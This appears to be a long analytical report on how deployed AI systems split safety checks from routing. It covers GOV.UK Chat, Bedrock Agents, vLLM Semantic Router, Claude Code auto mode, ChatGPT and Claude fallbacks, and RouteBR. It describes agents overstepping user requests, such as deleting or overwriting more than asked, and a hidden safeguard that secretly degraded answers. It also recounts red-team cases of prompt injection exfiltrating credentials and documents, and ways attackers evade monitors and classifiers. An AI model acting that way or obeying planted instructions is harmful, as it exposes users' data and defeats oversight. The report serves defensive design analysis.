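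The bank could make this harder by giving the same reply in both cases, although refusals would be less helpful to honest customers. It could also limit how many blocked messages an account can send. Shafran and colleagues considered monitoring individual users for unusual routing patterns, but noted that attackers can evade this by creating new accounts. Creating accounts is easy on many websites but much harder at a bank that checks each customer's identity first.

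## How do deployed agents divide the two jobs?

The developers of GOV.UK Chat, Amazon Bedrock Agents, the vLLM Semantic Router and Claude Code have described how their systems handle safety and decide what happens next. Their accounts are good evidence of what the designers chose, and sometimes of why, but none includes measurements of joint failures.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using guidance from the British government's website, and its question router is a coupled component. The Government Digital Service (GDS) gives a language model a fixed set of response strategies, and the model picks one for each message. It might treat the message as a greeting, a request for advice or a genuine question for the search system. GDS also relies on this choice to keep the system from answering harmful or irrelevant questions. This arrangement couples the two jobs most tightly of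 the five, because a single list of labels handles both.

Separately from the router, ordinary code searches each new question for patterns that look like email addresses, phone numbers or card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025, describes the card pattern as a string of 16 digits. That rule would also block a harmless 16-digit reference number, and a phone number spelled out in words would probably get past the code. These errors depend on the characters in the message rather than on a model's interpretation of it, so there is little reason to expect them on the same questions that the router misinterprets.

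GOV.UK Chat uses a separate model call to decide whether the question is a jailbreak attempt, and this call returns pass or fail. After the model writes an answer, another call checks it for problems such as personal data, advice on illegal acts and political rhetoric. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a guide for the system's programmers, this call returns the numbers of any rules the answer broke.

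The calls are separate, but in October 2025 GDS listed a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for routing questions, writing answers and running the guardrails. A weakness in that model could affect all three. The output check has an advantage because it reads the answer, and a harmful answer may be easier to recognize than the disguised question that led to it.

The model is probably still shared, though GDS has since published less about this. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), which GDS updated in March 2026, describes the system as running on the same model as Anthropic's chatbot but doesn't give a version. The programmers' guide, updated in April, still describes guardrails as another call to "the LLM". In May, GDS referred to "Anthropic models" in the plural, so it may now use different versions of Claude for different calls.

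GDS has also merged several safety checks into one. In 2024, its testers got the chatbot to produce problematic answers that the team didn't think it could prevent by rewording the prompt. The team considered three remedies, according to *Output guardrails* (2024):

- A separate call for each rule would be transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive, and more likely to exceed the provider's usage limits.
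- A single call covering all the rules would be faster and cheaper, but it would be harder to see what had gone wrong, and the complex prompt might cause failures.
- A model trained specially for the task would be accurate, but would need a large set of examples and later retraining.

The team chose the single call, which then went to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It had done well in tests, and the team had a deadline for a pilot. The team worried more about false blocks than missed bad answers, which it considered acceptable in a closed pilot.

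That last reason no longer applies, because GDS began opening the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026. The output check was still a single call in April. Since the pilot, GDS has developed its guardrails with lawyers, content designers and the government's AI Security Institute, so the current check may be much better than the one it chose in a hurry. But the 2024 tests don't support the router's design, because they compared ways of enforcing several safety rules, not ways of combining safety with routing.

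GDS measures its classifiers by precision (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of items deserving a flag that got one), but it gives no figures for either and has described failures only qualitatively. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that internal testing produced jailbreaks. By October 2025, outside testers had found the system resilient overall, but they warned that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak attempt would fail.

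A false pass can do less harm here than at the bank because GOV.UK Chat only supplies information and can't act for a user. The worst result is a bad answer, which the output check might stop. But GDS plans to experiment with agents and new tools, and the same router error would matter more if a strategy could submit a form.

### Amazon Bedrock Agents

AWS gives customers a gate and a router for their agents, but it disables the gate, the pre-processing prompt described earlier, by default for every supported model. If a customer enables the gate and the model judges the input invalid, the agent stops before orchestration, the stage at which it plans and calls tools, according to AWS's *PreProcessingParsedResponse*. Customers can also write their own code to interpret the model's output, and this code can block the input if that output is malformed.

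With the gate on, the design is two calls with different prompts, often to the same model. Turning the gate off leaves only the router, which AWS didn't design to judge safety. The router has no label for unsafe requests. It can only name an agent or answer "undecidable", which covers requests that are unclear, fit no agent or need several.

If the bank built its assistant this way without the gate, even a perfect router would send the scam victim's request to the payments agent. A question about how to get round the bank's identity check may fit no agent, in which case the router would return "undecidable" and the request would go to the supervisor, which can call on all the other agents. Leaving "refuse" out of the router's labels keeps a routing label from also serving as a safety decision, but it only makes sense if something else decides whether a request is safe.

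AWS also sells guardrails, like the one that stopped Unit 42's attacks, but a customer has to attach one to the agent. AWS's *Prompt injection security* recommends attaching a guardrail and enabling the pre-processing prompt, as well as giving agents only the access they need. A customer with both the guardrail and the prompt has two gates with different designs, which is closer to having two different models read the same input.

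The defaults reflect how AWS divides responsibility. It secures the underlying service, while customers must protect their own applications against prompt injection. AWS compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. Database providers also leave that problem to the programmers who use their products. The comparison is only partly apt, because programmers have a dependable fix for SQL injection but not for prompt injection. Customers who accept the defaults get a working router and no gate, as in the sample application that Unit 42 attacked. AWS's guides to these features give no error rates for the safety prompt or the routing classifier.

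### The vLLM Semantic Router

The vLLM Semantic Router is free software that routes each request to one of several language models, rather than to a tool. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that gathers evidence about safety and routing separately, then combines it in one decision.

The evidence consists of up to 13 kinds of signal. Simple code detects keywords, language, message length and the user's role. Among other things, small classifiers estimate a request's subject and difficulty and check for personal data and jailbreak attempts. The signals run at the same time, and none uses another's result.

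Ordinary code then applies rules written by the operator. Each rule combines signals using AND, OR and NOT, and leads to a route. If several rules match, the code follows the one with the highest priority. One of the routes is refusal, which returns a fixed reply without sending the request to any language model.

The system therefore picks the outcome from a single list, as with the bank's five labels, and every false pass is also a misroute. But it records which signals fired, so an operator can tell whether the jailbreak classifier missed an attack or detected it and was overridden by a badly written rule.

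When a rule combines safety with subject matter, a routing error can cause a gate error. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the operator refuses messages about economics if their jailbreak score reaches 0.4, and other messages only if it reaches 0.65. The operator would refuse a manipulative message about a bank transfer that scores 0.5 if the subject classifier labeled it economics, but would let it through if the classifier labeled it computing.

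The operator's settings matter as much as the classifiers. To save time, the software computes only the signals that at least one rule uses, so jailbreak detection never runs unless someone writes a rule for it. Liu and colleagues outline four example deployments, including one for healthcare, and none lists jailbreak detection among its active signals. These are illustrations, but a busy operator might well copy one. The operator can also let the most confident rule win instead of the one with the highest priority. Refusal rules are then no longer guaranteed to take precedence, because an ordinary keyword match counts as fully confident. Liu and colleagues recommend this setting only for experiments.

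Checking the rules for conflicts in advance is difficult. Liu and colleagues point out that engineers can use standard methods for verifying logic circuits to find combinations of signals that match conflicting rules. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026), a study of this router's rule language, adds that software can detect conflicts between exact conditions. But predicting when two classifiers will both fire requires knowing what messages users will send, which operators generally don't.

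The safety and subject classifiers usually share a base model, to which each adds a small set of trained weights called an adapter. This saves memory. Six classifiers need about 575 megabytes this way, compared with 3,438 if each has its own copy of the base model. The classifiers are therefore more separate than two calls to one model, but less separate than two different models. The adapters are trained on different data, such as exam questions for subjects and known attacks for jailbreaks, but a message that the shared model represents poorly could cause errors in several classifiers at once. An operator can reduce this risk by using a separately hosted guard model for jailbreaks.

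Safety checks seem to add delay when the classifiers share a chip, although Liu and colleagues argue that they add none because the classifiers run in parallel and the user waits only for the slowest. In their own measurements on one AMD processor, a single classifier took 6 milliseconds to read a text of about 400 words, while three running together took 19, about as long as running them one after another. The delay is still too short for a user to notice.

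They don't report how often the safety classifiers are wrong. Their tests confirm that the system blocks a jailbreak and detects personal data, which shows that the parts are connected properly but doesn't measure their accuracy. The project has an open task on Good First Issue, a site that lists work for volunteer programmers, to establish baseline measurements for subject routing, personal-data detection and jailbreak detection. All three would have to be measured on the same requests to reveal joint failures.

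*The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter order for the same project. One classifier labels every request safe or unsafe, and a second sorts the unsafe ones into nine kinds of hazard. The operator can then block a request, log it, or send it to a model better suited to that hazard. If the first classifier wrongly labels a request safe, the second can't correct the mistake because it never receives the request.

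### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, separates choosing an action from deciding whether to allow it. It originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a classifier decides instead. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The agent does the router's job, though without lanes like the bank's, when it chooses a tool and what to do with it. The classifier can only allow or block that choice.

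Fixed rules determine which actions the classifier checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier does not check calls to read-only tools, edits to files inside the user's project, or actions the user has approved in advance. Anthropic suspends advance approvals broad enough to let the agent run any program. The classifier checks everything else, including other commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents.

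The classifier is a Claude model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

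The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic showed it only the actions, it missed the fewest of these but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

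When the agent hands work to a sub-agent, the classifier checks the task before the handoff and reviews what the sub-agent did afterward. The first check exists because the sub-agent treats its instructions as if they came from the user, so a task the user never requested would look authorized to it. After the second check, the classifier can only attach a warning.

Each decision has up to two stages. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic reports these results:

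| Stage | False blocks, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action goes ahead if either stage allows it, unlike with the backup described earlier, where an action has to pass both checks. The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the first had caught. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

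Of the four developers' figures, the 17% comes closest to measuring a joint failure. All 52 actions were real mistakes by the agent, such as deleting more than the user asked, so the figure is the chance that the gate errs when the agent has already chosen badly. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and the set includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. Calculating a joint failure rate would also require knowing how often the agent makes such mistakes, which Anthropic doesn't report.

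The classifier may have missed some dangerous actions because it misread the user's request in the same way as the agent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The agent and the classifier, both Claude models, took a vague request as permission. The lower miss rate on synthetic thefts fits this explanation, since the agent hadn't chosen those actions itself. But sending private data to a stranger is also easier to recognize as wrong, which could also explain the lower rate.

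Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following counts:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

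Auto mode caught 89% of the commands and the testers caught 13.6%. If their misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, compared with the actual 110, so the misses were only weakly correlated (a phi of about 0.09). A tired human reviewer added to the classifier would still have caught only six more commands. However, the testers had no projects at risk, and people might be more careful with their own work.

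The classifier does worse on cases built to be ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission, or 81%. The scenarios deliberately varied how clear the permission was and how much damage was possible, so this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Only 64 of the 115 missed actions reached the classifier. The fixed rules let the other 51 through without a check, so even a perfect classifier could not have caught them.

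Anthropic doesn't rely on the classifier alone. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt contained some routine steps and an instruction to send the employee's access credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee had typed the request, so a check based on the user's intentions had nothing unusual to detect, as with the bank's scam victim.

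Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocking traffic to unknown addresses and keeping credentials out of the agent's reach, would reliably stop such an attack. It has since instructed the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, even at the user's request, but that still depends on a model detecting the attempt.

Limits enforced by ordinary code can fail too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The code confirmed that the destination was approved but didn't check whose account would receive the files. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own access token.

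## What happens when a safety verdict chooses which model answers?

Sending flagged requests to a fallback model couples safety and routing only partly, because the safety verdict changes which model answers but not which tools or lanes are available. Users whose requests are flagged by mistake still get an answer. Correctly flagged requests also reach the fallback model, so the protection depends on how that model handles them.

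ChatGPT has sent messages from distressed users to models that OpenAI considered more careful, while Claude sends requests on dangerous subjects to less capable models.

### Overriding a router, or training it to weigh safety

Suppose a customer writes to the bank's information lane, "I can't pay any of this and I don't see the point any more." A router that judges only difficulty might give such a short message to the lane's small model. The bank could add a separate check that overrides the router and sends any message that shows signs of distress to the strong model, regardless of how much money the small model would save.

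The bank could instead train a single router to predict how each model would do on a request, and to choose the model with the highest score:

score = expected quality − a × cost − b × risk of harm

The developer sets the weights a and b. This router can learn things the override can't, such as that one model is safer on questions about debt and another on questions about fraud. But if the bank raises a to save money, the router will move some distressed customers to the small model, even though nobody has changed the safety setting. The routing edit that changed what the bank's assistant allowed was the same kind of fault.

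Claude's fallback involves no such trade-off. The user picks the model, and a safety classifier can switch the request to another, so every classifier error is also a routing error, as with the single list of labels.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

OpenAI introduced automatic routing with GPT-5 in August 2025. The router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes users who missed the older models they had relied on.

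The next month, OpenAI announced a second use for the router. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. The system routed each message separately, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that users otherwise got no notice. A user who had chosen an older model to talk about a bereavement could therefore get a few replies from a different one and not know why the tone had changed.

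OpenAI soon began sending sensitive messages to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, if the user had chosen automatic routing or a non-reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 3 October had made GPT-5 Instant as good as the reasoning model at responding to distress. The entry gives no figures, and it covers only distress, not the resistance to manipulation that OpenAI had also cited a month earlier.

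On 11 December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its Free and Go plans to reasoning models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that WIRED found the change in the release notes. In its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI gives user choice as the reason and doesn't mention distress. Because of the October update, the protection no longer needed a reasoning model. But OpenAI had made its claim about GPT-5 Instant, and the new default for these users was GPT-5.2 Instant.

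### When the feature goes

Paid users kept automatic routing for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a 2026 version that could still move complex requests to a reasoning model, unless the user turned this off. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired this complexity-based switching for its Plus and Pro plans but said that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated this in mid-October, but by the end of the month OpenAI had removed the sentence and the neighbouring ones about complex requests. The removal may only have been tidying, and the September entry is still in the release notes, so safety switching probably still applies to Plus and Pro users. Free and Go users now get GPT-5.6 Luna for both quick answers and harder questions, and the help page doesn't describe any safety switching for them.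 Business customers still have a setting for automatic extra thinking, and OpenAI gives Enterprise administrators controls over automatic routing.

A protection built into a product feature can disappear for reasons unrelated to safety, such as cost or complaints about the feature. Suppose the bank builds its distress check into the router that sends easy questions to a small model to save money. A year later, the small model is good enough to answer every question, so the bank removes the router. This removes the distress check too, unless someone has recorded it as a safety function and made a team responsible for it.

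OpenAI has used two ways of avoiding this. In October 2025, it trained the ordinary model to respond well. This approach avoids the detector's errors because every message gets the same model, but the developer has to repeat the safety tests whenever it replaces that model. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026 and has changed the default model several times since. In September 2026, it removed the router but kept the override, which relies on a detector that can still miss messages.

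### Claude's classifier fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that can stop the model from answering. It offered the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, called Claude Mythos 5, only to selected organizations. For everyone else, the classifiers determine how much of the model's ability is available.

At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. Flagged requests went to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate could vary widely between users because Anthropic had deliberately set the biology classifier to catch almost every biology question, so a biologist might have triggered it in most sessions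 and a novelist in none.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. In Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the tasks. But Anthropic turned off the fallback for those tests, so flagged requests got no answer. The results therefore don't show how much help an attacker would get from Opus 4.8 after a request is flagged.

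#### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that would make Claude's help less effective, without telling the user, when a request concerned the development of frontier language models. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports the outcry that followed and Anthropic's apology, which WIRED published. Anthropic promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like the others.

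Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false blocks. The first point is fair, since an attacker learns from each visible refusal, as in the earlier example of the bank's two replies. But a hidden false block is much worse for the user, who gets a weakened answer, takes it for the model's best work and has no reason to report a mistake.

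In June, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that the classifiers stopped before any output. To discourage probing, it now charges for them in biology, distillation and frontier model development, the categories where it says false blocks are rarest.

#### The August update

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for allowed and restricted content, consulted experts, and produced new training data from the revised rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model, which by then was the newer Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

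About 85 of every 100 biology requests that used to fall back no longer do. Most of these were presumably false blocks, many of them very likely harmless requests that Anthropic had chosen to block as a precaution. Some could be harmful requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use content, but it doesn't give a miss rate, so the number of harmful requests missed is unknown.

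#### How Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 behave

Anthropic has since extended the fallback to its Opus models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the following rules:

| Flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Goes to Opus 4.8 | Goes to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | No fallback | Goes to Opus 5 |
| Some frontier model development | No fallback | Goes to Opus 5 |
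| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A security report in a search result can therefore trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. A third party could also plant text in a file to force the adversarial downgrade described earlier.

After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the flagged message is still in the conversation, the classifier may flag it again. Users can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses when a message is flagged, and they can edit the message or choose another model.

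Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that developers who build on Claude must ask for the fallback in every request, and that code for a retry button or a tool result can easily leave the setting out. Without it, a flagged request ends in a refusal, so the mistake fails closed. A flagged request is also refused if the fallback model is overloaded. When several agents work on one task, only the agent with the flagged request moves to the weaker model. A developer who records only which model the application asked for won't know that part of the work came from another one.

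OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has used a similar fallback. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes classifiers that send suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a weaker model, with a notice to the user. It reports that legitimate programming often triggers these classifiers. Repeated flags can move all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead tells the user that a request needs extra checks and offers a retry on a faster, less capable model.

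### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

A simple calculation shows why a company might set a fallback to trigger more readily than a refusal. Suppose help from the strong model is worth 10 points to an honest user but does 100 points of harm if the user is a criminal. Help from the weaker model is worth 8 points and does 20 points of harm, and a refusal scores zero in both cases. If the chance that a request is malicious is p, the expected scores are:

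- strong model: 10 × (1 − p) − 100p
- weaker model: 8 × (1 − p) − 20p
- refusal: 0

The strong model scores best when p is below about 2.4%, the weaker model between 2.4% and 29%, and refusal above that. Without the weaker model, the company would refuse everything above about 9%. Adding the weaker model therefore makes the system more cautious about requests between 2.4% and 9%, which the strong model would otherwise answer, and more helpful with those between 9% and 29%.

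The benefit depends on the weaker model being nearly as useful to honest users. That is plausible for a question about a security setting but not for drug research, where Anthropic admits that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional work.

A false flag also affects more messages when the switch to a weaker model is permanent. Suppose each conversation has 20 messages, and the classifier wrongly flags each message with a probability of 0.25%. About 4.9% of conversations will have at least one false flag. If each switch lasts for one message, as in ChatGPT's 2025 system, the weaker model answers 0.25% of messages. If it lasts for the rest of the conversation, the weaker model answers about 2.6%, ten times as many. In practice, false flags would cluster in conversations about sensitive subjects, which would reduce the difference.

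A false pass sends a harmful request to the strongest model, which can still refuse because its training is separate from the classifiers. In ChatGPT's case, a false pass left a distressed user with the model they had already chosen, so the loss was the difference between that model's reply and the reply from the model they would have been routed to.

Even a correct flag can leave some harm. One of Anthropic's outside testers found Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards more robust than those of Opus 4.8, the model that received the flagged requests. The expected harm from a malicious request is:

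chance that the model helps × harm its help can do

If the weaker model is four times as likely to help as the stronger one, the fallback reduces harm only if the weaker model's help is less than a quarter as dangerous. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the weaker model was about seven times as likely to help. A company that relies on a fallback needs to measure how often each model helps and how dangerous that help is.

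### Can a router learn which model is safest?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide in advance where flagged requests go. A router could instead learn which of many models is least likely to answer each request harmfully. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested whether this is better than always using one model. Its routers selected models based only on the risk of harm, not cost or difficulty.

The main data were 44 models' responses to 393 harmful requests in seven categories, taken from the HELM Safety benchmark. A response counted as harmful if either of two AI judges had marked it harmful. The router used the request to predict each model's chance of giving a harmful response, then picked the model with the lowest chance.

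The researchers measured the accuracy of these predictions by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen harmful response than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They gave a router artificial predictions of varying quality to find how accurate the predictions had to be for it to do better than a single model. The router needed an AUROC of about 0.68 with all 44 models available and about 0.79 with only two.

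A real predictor scored 0.65, below both thresholds, when the test requests came from categories it hadn't seen in training. A much larger text model raised the score to 0.69, barely above the lower threshold. The original predictor scored 0.86 when the requests were split at random, so that every category could appear in training.

This difference is an effect of distribution shift, which means that the requests a system receives differ from those in its training data. It also affects the choice of the single model for comparison. Some researchers choose the model that did best on the test itself, which a developer can't do before deployment. Bhatti and Vaddina compared this with choosing the model on training data. The table gives the rates of harmful responses for unfamiliar categories:

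| Models available | Best single model, chosen on the test | Single model, chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router loses clearly to the model chosen with hindsight and narrowly beats the one a developer could have chosen. But it hardly did any routing. The researchers had let it blend its prediction for each request with the model's average risk:

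score = λ × predicted risk for this request + (1 − λ) × average predicted risk

The router relies entirely on the individual request when λ is 1 and always picks the same model when λ is 0. Tuning on the training data usually set λ to 0. With two models available, 98% of the router's gain came from choosing a better single model for all requests, and with more than two, all of the gain did. Blending the two approaches lowered the required AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.63, which explains how a predictor at 0.65 could still do slightly better.

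For familiar categories, by contrast, the tuned router often sent different requests to different models and beat even the single model chosen with hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. So learned routing may work for a bank that sees the same few scams every week, but the bank shouldn't expect the same result for a new kind of scam.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. With 44 models, choosing the single model without hindsight made results 11.3 percentage points worse when either judge's verdict counted, but only 1.2 points worse when the GPT judge's verdict alone did. Copyright requests also accounted for much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar categories. Always using the safest model would mean more refusals of harmless requests, since the lowest-harm model of the 44 refused them 1.62 times as often as the median model.

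The results aren't direct evidence against Claude's fallback, which has a different purpose. Sending every request to Opus 4.8 might be safer than using the classifiers, but users would lose Fable 5's abilities on harmless subjects too.

A router that chooses an agent's model before the work starts can also miss danger that arrives later, in a web page or a file. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router of this kind would reduce harm by at most two percentage points on AgentDojo, which tests agents against hidden instructions. One of the models was already almost perfectly safe on that test, which left little room for improvement, so the limit could be higher for a group of models with different weaknesses.

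One simulated system hands a task to a fallback model partway through if the first model doesn't point out a hidden instruction. An attacker who knew which model was running could choose wording that cut GPT-5.4's rate of pointing out such instructions from 22.6% to 3.0%, which sent more tasks to the fallback. Depending on the fallback model, the same attack raised or lowered the whole system's estimated harm.

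## Does separating the two decisions work better, and what does it cost?

Separating the two decisions works best when ordinary code can make the safety decision from records that a customer's words can't change. In the most direct test so far, this design was about as accurate as a single model call with the same rules. Its main advantages were that no wording could override the rules and that engineers could check them without running a model. Splitting the work between two language models costs more and has less evidence to support it.

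### How RouteBR reaches a decision

RouteBR, the customer-service design by Cao and colleagues, uses one model call followed by ordinary code. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the message, the recent conversation, a list of five services and a list of objects, such as investment funds. It returns one object and up to three services in order of preference. It doesn't see the rules or the state of the session.
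2. The code checks that the services and the object are on the lists, and that the object suits the first-choice service. If the output fails these checks, the model may correct the format once but may not change its choice.
3. The code looks up the state of the session and goes through the rules in order of priority. The first rule that matches decides whether to allow the request, ask for clarification, defer it, hand it to a person or reject it.
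4. If the rule allows the request but the service needs an object and the model found none, the code asks the customer to clarify. Otherwise it sends the request to the service.

The model's second and third choices never run, even if a rule blocks the first, but engineers can read them to see which services the model confuses.

RouteBR fails closed when the model's output is malformed. But its last rule allows anything that no earlier rule has stopped, so it lets through any danger that nobody wrote a rule for. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require it to block anything that no rule explicitly allows.

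### Code against a single call

Cao and colleagues compared RouteBR with two designs in which a single model call produces the whole answer, one with the complete rules and one without the complete rules. An outcome counted as correct only if the system sent a permitted request to the right service with the right object, or stopped a forbidden request in the right way.

The main test had 200 cases. A second test had 40 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same request but differed in one fact about the session, such as whether the customer had permission. The system should proceed in one case and stop in the other, and a pair counted as correct only if the system got both right. The last two columns of the table combine the two tests.

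| Design | Correct outcomes (200 cases) | Correct pairs (of 40) | False passes (of 166) | False blocks (of 114) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteBR | 97.5% | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Single call with the rules | 95.5% | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Single call without the rules | 41.0% | 4 | 127 | 2 |

The call without the rules, described at the start, named the right service in 94% of the 200 cases but made 96 false passes. A developer who measured only its routing would have thought it nearly ready to use.

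RouteBR's lead over the single call with the rules is much smaller and could easily be due to chance. Two equally good designs would differ by at least this much about a third of the time (p = 0.344). This p-value implies that RouteBR alone was right in seven cases and the single call alone in three. The single call did better on the pairs, but that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.25 on the same kind of test).

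RouteBR's errors were nearly all misroutes. The model proposed the wrong service in ten of the 200 cases. In five, the request had to stop anyway, so the mistake had no effect. In four, the model confused account analysis with information lookup. In the last, it chose advice for a support request. The code found no object for the advice service and asked the customer to clarify instead of letting the request through. This was RouteBR's only gate error, and it was also a joint failure because a misroute caused it.

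The single call with the rules got nine outcomes wrong. One was a false pass, two were false blocks, and the other six had the wrong service, object or way of stopping.

RouteBR also confused account analysis with information lookup in the three pairs it missed. Its code decided permission correctly for all 80 requests in the pairs. The single call may have routed better because the rules gave it extra clues about what each service does, but the study doesn't test this.

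### What the code checks add

To measure what the rule check contributed, the researchers removed it and reran the paired requests with the same model proposals. Correct outcomes fell from 96.2% to 46.2%, and all 40 requests that should have been stopped went through. This confirms that the code stops these requests, but the result was inevitable because the model is never given the rules.

Disabling the object check had the opposite effect. In a separate set of 40 cases, the system asked for clarification on all 22 requests that should have gone ahead, because it treats an unchecked object as missing.

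RouteBR's record of no false passes also calls for some caution, because the researchers based the answer key on the same rules that the code applies. The code could disagree with the key only if the model's choice of service changed which rule applied. The test therefore measures how well a system follows its rules, not whether those rules stop the right requests, such as the scam victim's transfer to a "safe account".

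Tests with different models give more useful evidence. On 160 other cases, six models from several companies reached the right outcome 95.6% to 97.5% of the time, and none made a false pass. Their false-block rates ranged from zero to 6.6%. The bank could therefore replace the model in a system like RouteBR without testing whether the new one obeys the rules. It would still have to test the routing, partly because a new pattern of misroutes could change which rules apply. A system that makes both decisions in a single call needs a full safety test for every new model.

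The experiment covers a small part of what a bank would need. The researchers wrote the requests themselves, based on patterns at one financial institution, and invented the rules and the session records. Three engineers from the institution reviewed the labels together, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed. The rules check eight facts for exact matches, and none involves an amount or a date. They therefore can't express the bank's most useful defence against the scam, which is to pause large transfers to a payee added the same day. No attacker tried to manipulate the system, and no request reached a live service.

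Separating the two decisions can add little overhead. RouteBR makes one model call per request, as the coupled designs do, and its code takes almost no time to run.

### Checking a tool after the model chooses it

RouteBR's code checks the model's choice after the model makes it. A developer could also hide forbidden tools from the model in advance. *AgentWeave* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2026) does this with software that removes tools not allowed for the user's role or location, then keeps only the remaining tools that seem relevant.

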